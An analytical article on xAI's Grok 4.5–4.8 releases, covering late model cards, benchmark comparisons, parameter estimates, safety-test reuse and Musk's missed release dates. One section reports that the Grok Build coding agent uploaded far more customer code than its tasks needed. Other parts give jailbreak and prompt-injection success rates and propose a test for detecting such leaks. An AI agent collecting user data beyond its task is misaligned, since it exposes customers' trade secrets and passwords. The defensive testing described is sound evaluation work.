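Grok 4.5 launched without a model card, as Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* and the newsletter handyai reported in *Model Drop*. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days later. SB 53 was already in force, so if Grok 4.5 is a frontier model, xAI published the required information late, unless it had posted it elsewhere on its website on 8 July.

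It is unclear whether xAI published a model card for Grok 4.6 when it released the model on 12 August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) says it was the second release in a row without a card, but the card is dated 12 August. Forkast, whose reporters appear to be AI systems, may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it after that date. Five days after the release, xAI revised the card and corrected results for hacking, self-harm, honesty and legal work.

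SpaceXAI's launch announcement for Grok 4.7 included a few safety results but did not mention a model card. The company reported that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests in an internal hacking test and came first, with 62.4%, in a biosafety test by an outside company, LatchBio. For Grok 4.8, xAI appears to have published neither a model card nor any safety results, so the only relevant safety document is its general framework.

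### The Grok Build uploads

In July 2026, Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was uploading far more of its customers' code than their tasks required. Code often contains trade secrets and sometimes passwords, so this was a serious fault even if nobody misused the files.

In the Grok 4.5 card, published the same month, xAI wrote that the refusal results also applied to Grok Build. None of the card's tests measures what data leaves the customer's computer, so they would not detect a program that sends too many files, even if the model it runs refuses every harmful request.

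Such a test is simple. Engineers create a project in which they know which files each job needs, and plant a unique phrase in each file that no job needs. They also add a fake password and some files that the user has told the agent to ignore. They then run various jobs, record everything the agent sends, capturing it before it is encrypted, and search the record for the planted text.

They also compare the amount of data sent with the amount needed. If a job requires five 20-kilobyte files from a 1-gigabyte project, an agent that uploads the whole project sends 10,000 times as much as necessary. Some excess is normal, because an agent has to look through files to find the ones it needs, so the company should set a limit in advance.

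A routine upload, unlike a rare harm, shows up in the first test session. If Grok Build's uploads were routine, either nobody at xAI measured them before release or someone did and considered them acceptable. More testing would fix the problem if nobody measured them. If someone accepted them, xAI needs a clear rule about what the product may collect and a plain notice to customers. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies' openness, had already given xAI 0 for telling users that their data goes into training.

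Grok Bot needs the same test on a larger scale, because it can read a customer's email and accounts as well as files.

### Which tests xAI must run again

Grok 4.8 has a larger base model than earlier Groks, revised fine-tuning data and a new inference engine. xAI can reuse its test questions and grading programs, as it did with Grok 4's refusal test in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). But most of the old results come from models too different from Grok 4.8 to show how safe it is.

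Scores can move even when less changes. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 differ mainly in their later training. The Grok 4.6 card compares them.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests granted under standard jailbreaks (tricks to get past refusals) | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful requests granted on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
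| Unsupported claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Correct answers to questions about hacking | 83.2% | 90.1% |

The newer model resisted one set of jailbreaks far better than Grok 4.5 did and another set worse, so Grok 4.5's results did not carry over to it. xAI does not say how many questions each test had, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

A new base model needs new tests for dangerous knowledge and skills, since models acquire most of these in pretraining. Engineers must run the tests with safeguards off, or the results will measure refusals instead of ability. The first Grok 4.5 model card listed a score of 0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, because Opus had refused every task. Six days later, SpaceXAI replaced that score with Anthropic's own figure for Opus without safeguards, 78.1%, which is almost as high as Grok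 4.5's 80.4%.

New fine-tuning data and RL can change how readily a model refuses, lies or flatters, even on subjects the new data doesn't cover, so tests of these behaviors have to wait until training is nearly over. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results from a "near-final" copy, while the later cards mostly use the final one. If xAI keeps training Grok 4.8 during the soft rollout, each new build needs at least a shorter round of the same tests, and so does the fast variant.

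The new inference engine should change much less. Engineers can check this by running the same weights on both engines and looking at every request that one refused and the other granted. Comparing total scores is less reliable because they vary by chance. A model that grants 0.93% of harmful requests, as Grok 4.6 did in xAI's general test, would grant about nine out of 1,000 on average, but anything from four to fifteen would be normal.

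Filters that screen requests before the model sees them are an exception, because their results don't depend on the model. The filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when an attacker added text designed to mislead it. Those figures would still hold if xAI had kept the filter and the requests had stayed similar. But xAI replaced all its safeguards for Grok 4.7, and it is unknown whether Grok 4.8 uses the new ones. Even an unchanged filter needs a quick check that the new engine sends requests through it.

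| Earlier result or material | Can xAI use it for Grok 4.8? |
|---|---|
| Test questions and grading programs | Yes, unless the questions have leaked into the training data |
| Tests of a separate input filter | Yes, if the filter and the kinds of request are the same |
| Dangerous knowledge and skills | No, because the base model is new |
| Refusals, jailbreaks and honesty | No, because the fine-tuning data and the RL run are new |
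| Grok 4.8's own results on the old engine | Yes, if a direct comparison finds no important differences |
| Prompt injection, payments and uploads in Grok Bot | No, because they depend on the model and the product together |

The last row is the most urgent for the soft rollout, because chat results don't reliably carry over to agents. Grok 4.1 with extended reasoning granted 7% of harmful requests in chat but 14% in a test where it acted as an agent, and 5% of prompt injection attacks on it succeeded. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards list no separate test of prompt injection, although Grok Bot reads strangers' emails and web pages every day.

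## Comparing Grok 4.8 with Grok 4.7, and the dates with events

Grok 4.7 is the natural standard for judging Grok 4.8. xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026, and outsiders have had time to test it.

### What Grok 4.7 can do

SpaceXAI kept Grok 4.6's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. The launch announcement compares the models on seven tests. AA Briefcase scores are ratings like those used in chess, and the other scores are percentages.

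| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 (office work) | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long jobs at a command line) | 38.0 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
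| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven benchmarks and nearly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench. It beat Fable 5.1 on three and lost to it on four, one of them by almost 20 points.

The comparison with Grok 4.6 somewhat overstates Grok 4.7's improvement. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at its highest effort setting on every test but DeepSWE, and Grok 4.6 one level lower. A higher setting lets a model reason for longer, which can change its score a lot. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, at ten times the cost.

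Grok 4.7 also costs more to use than its prices suggest. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) cites Artificial Analysis measurements in which the model wrote about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6 on the same work. An average task cost $3.74 with Grok 4.7 at its highest setting, against $1.86 with Grok 4.6 at the default. With both at the default, Grok 4.7 still cost about 47% more. Either a lighter length penalty or RL on harder tasks would have this effect.

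Cross (2026) reports in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* that Grok 4.7 answered 47% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and had a hallucination rate of 29%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate over only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so Grok 4.7 gave wrong answers to about 15% of all questions and mostly declined to answer the other 38%. Cross also advises legal teams to plan for roughly five runs per success, since one run in five succeeds. That would be right only if every task had the same chance of success, because more runs won't help if the model always solves one task in five and never solves the other four.

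Scores from different months are hard to compare because the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, lists the same model at 31. The cost per task rose from $0.84 to $4.68, although xAI had not raised its main prices. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones, and the model itself had not become worse. Comparing Grok 4.8's first index score with Grok 4.6's 61 from August will therefore be meaningless.

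Version 5 of the index, from 27 October, ranked Opus 5.5 first with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and a Google model was sixth with 50. If Artificial Analysis included Grok 4.7, the model scored 50 or lower. No Grok model led any of the index's nine component tests.

### How many parameters?

Sources give conflicting parameter counts for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, mostly because they differ on which model carried which name. SpaceXAI's announcement gives no parameter count, but it describes a new and larger base model for Grok 4.7. That supports 快科技's figures over the July report's 2 trillion for Grok 4.6. If Grok 4.6 had already had 2 trillion parameters, Grok 4.7 would have been only about 5% larger at 快科技's figure of 2.1 trillion, probably too small an increase to advertise. The most likely sequence is therefore 1.5 trillion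 for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, about 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7 and 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8.

On these figures Grok 4.8 is only 19% larger than Grok 4.7, while Grok 4.7 was 40% larger than Grok 4.6. In the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, the part of a model's loss that comes from its limited size shrinks in proportion to

*N*^(−0.34)

where *N* is the number of parameters. An increase of 19% reduces that part by about 6%, and one of 40% by about 11%. DeepMind fitted the formula to much smaller models without experts, so these are rough guides. But if Grok 4.8 turns out to be as different from Grok 4.7 as Musk says, its size is unlikely to be the main reason.

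### Musk's rankings

Musk's forecasts have become more modest as each release approached. In mid-August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A month later, a week before the release, he rated it equal to Opus 5.0 but not Opus 5.1, and said its handling of images and other media needed fixing, IT之家 reported. The later forecast was more accurate, since even in SpaceXAI's own table, Grok 4.7 scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the seven tests, and that model was already out when Musk made his August prediction.

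The same thing seems to be happening with Grok 4.8. In September Musk promised a clear improvement on Grok 4.7, and said only Grok 4.9 might reach the class of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable models. When asked on 10 November how Grok 4.8 compared with Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good" and called the Anthropic model a masterpiece, according to Schock. A chief executive has little reason to understate a coming product, so this answer is more believable than his praise for Grok 4.8.

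Musk now has his highest hopes for Grok 5. When an X user asked in September how close Grok 4.8 would come to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can), he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. In November 2025 he had put the chance of Grok 5 reaching AGI at about 10%, according to ITBear's *Grok 5迟迟未至，马斯克的10万亿参数豪赌何时兑现*. If Grok 5 follows the pattern of Grok 4.7, he will lower this forecast too before the release.

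A model's "class" also depends on the test. On GDPval, which covers professional work, SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.7 at 1,695 points, behind Fable 5.1 at 1,735 but well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 1,542. By that measure, Grok 4.7 had already passed Astra, which Musk didn't expect Grok to match until version 4.9. Yet Astra came second in Artificial Analysis's October index, which no longer included the company's version of GDPval.

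Musk's other claim about quality is that Grok's developers never tune it for leaderboards. Anyone with access to both models could test this by comparing Grok 4.8's gain over Grok 4.7 on public tests with its gain on private ones of similar difficulty. Developers can tune a model much more easily to questions they can see, so a much larger gain on the public tests would suggest tuning, or that some questions had leaked into the training data. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private questions or answers, which makes this comparison easier than it was a year ago.

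### Tests of Grok 4.8

By 6 December nobody appeared to have published a score for Grok 4.8, and Schock found no reliable figures for comparing it with its rivals.

An early result for an earlier Grok shows how little such figures can mean. In late 2025 an unnamed model, later identified as Grok 4.20, took part in Alpha Arena, a simulated trading contest in which each model had $10,000 and two weeks to make a profit. It gained 12% while models from OpenAI and Google lost money, according to Çelebi (2025), in *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*. Suppose that a risky portfolio's value typically varies by 50% over a year. Over two weeks it varies by

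50% / √26 ≈ 10%

so a gain of 12% is not unusual. If eight models traded at random and independently, the best of them would gain about 14% on average. The contest therefore gives almost no evidence of skill.

Ordinary benchmarks can also be too small to separate Grok 4.8 from Grok 4.7. If two models each solve about 40% of a set of tasks, the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

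1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / *n*)

for *n* tasks. That is 16 percentage points for the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the new tests in the October index, and about 4 points for the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, another. Testers can narrow the margin by comparing the models task by task and repeating each attempt, but a difference of two or three points on a small test would still show very little.

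### Why a better model wouldn't prove the software works

Besides rewriting its software, xAI changed the base model and the SFT data for Grok 4.8 and redid RL. If Grok 4.8 clearly beats Grok 4.7, any of these changes could have produced the gain.

A new stack that works perfectly does the same mathematics as the old one, only faster, so it produces essentially the same model. It improves quality only indirectly, for example if xAI uses the saved time for more RL. Errors in the new stack can make the model worse, but other changes could outweigh that harm, so Grok 4.8 could be better than Grok 4.7 even if the stack is faulty.

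An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. A company trains four copies of a small model, one for each combination of software and SFT data.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 60% | 64% |
| New software | 57% | 62% |

The full table shows that the new software lowers the score by two or three points, while the new data raises it by more. If the company tests only the two versions it sold, it sees a rise from 60% to 62% and concludes that everything went well.

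A disappointing Grok 4.8 would be just as hard to interpret, because poor SFT data or a badly chosen RL score could make the model worse even if the software worked perfectly.

### Comparisons that would separate the changes

xAI could extend the table to all four changes (size, SFT data, RL tasks and scoring, and software), but that would take 2⁴ = 16 training runs. A cheaper method is to train the complete new version, then undo one change at a time, which takes five runs. This shows how much each change contributes when the others are in place, but the contributions need not add up to the total. Suppose that a larger model alone gains 3 points, better data alone gains 2, and both together gain 8, perhaps because the larger model learns more from good examples. Undoing the data change then costs 5 points and undoing the size change costs 6, which makes 11 points of credit for a gain of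 8.

To test the software without repeating the pretraining, xAI could take one saved copy of Grok 4.8 from the end of pretraining and run the same SFT and a limited amount of RL on it with the old and the new programs, using the same data, tasks and scoring. Several pairs of runs would be better than one, since RL results vary by chance. If the scores of identical runs typically differ from their average by one point, xAI would need about four runs on each side to detect a two-point difference reliably, and about 16 to detect a one-point difference. A smaller model would need less compute, but the test would miss faults that appear only at full scale.

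The same method works for the SFT data, with both copies using the new software. xAI should test the two copies before and after RL, because a gain from cleaner data may disappear once RL has taught both copies the same skills.

To compare speed, xAI should measure how long each stack takes to reach the same quality. Suppose the new software completes each RL update three times as fast, but its engine and trainer match less closely, so the model needs 20% more updates to reach a given score. The new software then reaches that score 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 times as fast. Counting updates per hour would overstate this gain, and comparing only the final scores would miss it. xAI should also count the chips used, since a stack that finishes in half the time on twice as many chips uses the same number of chip-hours.

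Customers can make a rougher comparison by running Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8 at several effort settings, plotting score against cost per task, and seeing which model costs less at the same score. They can use the result to decide which model to buy, but not to judge whether xAI's engine is efficient, because xAI needn't base its prices on its costs. For example, it charged the same per token for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.6, although Grok 4.7 was larger.

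### Musk's dates and what happened

When Musk gives a release date, it is easier to check than his claims about software. The table includes the promises for which press accounts give a reasonably clear deadline. It also includes Grok 4.5 and 4.6, though those accounts report only how far training had got. Çelebi reports the promise for Grok 4.20, Axios the August one for Grok 4.7, and IT之家 the September ones for Grok 4.7 and 4.8. ITBear gives both dates for Grok 5. For models still unreleased, the delay is counted up to 6 December 2026.

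| Model | Date of statement | What Musk said | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 7 December 2025 | Out in three or four weeks, so by 4 January | In use in early 2026, exact date unclear | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | May 2026 | Pretraining finished | Released 8 July | No deadline |
| Grok 4.6 | July 2026 | Training in its last stage | Released 12 August | No deadline |
| Grok 4.7 | About 12 August 2026 | Out in three to four weeks, so 2 to 9 September | Released 21 September | 12 to 19 days |
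| Grok 4.7 | Before 12 September 2026 | Out on 12 September | Released 21 September | 9 days |
| Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 | A few more days | Released 21 September | Roughly kept |
| Grok 4.8 | 14 September 2026 | Pretraining ends and RL starts that week | Both had happened by 10 November | 0 to 51 days |
| Grok 4.8 | 10 November 2026 | Some Bot users get it that week | Testers reportedly had it by 29 November | 0 to 14 days |
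| Grok 4.8 | November 2026 | One or two weeks of polishing after that, so until 22 to 29 November | No general release | At least 7 to 14 days |
| Grok 5 | Probably November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Not released | At least 250 days |
| Grok 5 | 10 November 2026 | Perhaps two or three months | Deadline not reached | None yet |

Grok 4.20 was out before 30 April 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with its successor, Grok 4.3. The build in that comparison was numbered 0309, which may stand for 9 March. But it may not have been the first public version, so we can't tell from the number how late the model was.

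Musk has kept some promises. Grok 4.7 arrived nine days after he announced a delay of a few days, and the limited release of Grok 4.8 may have begun on time. He also came close to keeping a promise about quality. Axios reported that Grok 4.5 trailed the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic when it came out in July, and that Musk expected to beat them soon. Five weeks later, Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and came within two points of Anthropic's best model. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, saw the release as part of an effort to repair Grok's reputation.

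An average delay calculated from the table would mean very little, because several rows concern the same model, and a problem that makes Musk miss one date for a model will often make him miss the next. Only Grok 4.7, 4.8 and 5 have both a release deadline and a known miss. If Musk were as likely to meet a deadline as miss it, he would miss all three one time in eight. Even if the three cases are independent, three misses are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with him missing as few as 37% of his deadlines. The press is also more likely to recall a date he missed than one he met, and the table leaves out vague statements such as "soon".

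The ratio of actual to promised time is slightly more informative than the number of days late, because a long project has more time to go wrong. Grok 4.7 took 40 days from mid-August instead of the promised 21 to 28, or 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. Grok 5 has already taken at least 2.8 times as long as promised, if Musk gave the original date at an investment conference on 14 November 2025, where he described the model at length. Multiplying the latest forecast time for Grok 5 by 1.4 to 2.8 gives a release between about February and July 2027. This is a crude guess from two models, one still unfinished, so I would not rely on it for anything important.

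Grok 5 may not have been the same project throughout. In November 2025 Musk described a model with 6 trillion parameters. By April 2026 xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, and he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he said SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data the company had produced in 25 years. Grok 5 is late partly because the plan kept growing, and the company also rents out much of its computing capacity. According to ITBear, SpaceX's filings describe an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for Anthropic.

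### Did the delay buy anything?

ITBear reports that Musk responded in December to complaints about the delay. He said that xAI's engineers, including some who had written software for Starlink and Starship, had rebuilt the software stack for training, RL and inference, and that new models would gradually benefit from it.

The argument is reasonable, and its strength depends on how much training xAI still plans to do. In the earlier example, raising MFU from 10% to 40% saved a little over ten days per pretraining run. If the rewrite delayed Grok 4.8 by an assumed six weeks, four such runs would make up the lost time. Grok 5, at 6 trillion parameters, would be 2.4 times the size of Grok 4.8. If its active parameters and training text both grew by that factor, pretraining would need 5.8 times as many operations, and the same rise in MFU would save about 60 days in one run, more than the assumed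 delay. But if the old software already ran at 30%, going to 40% would save only about seven days on that larger run.

However, xAI fell behind its rivals while it waited. Grok 4.6 was close to the best models in August, but by late October no Grok model was among the top six on the new index. A delay of a few weeks sets a company back further when its rivals release new models every month.

If the new software speeds up xAI's work as much as Musk expects, the time between comparable releases should shrink. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6. By 6 December, 76 days had passed since Grok 4.7. One late model would be expected during a rewrite, so the interval between Grok 4.8 and Grok 4.9 will be a better test, unless xAI also makes the next model much larger.
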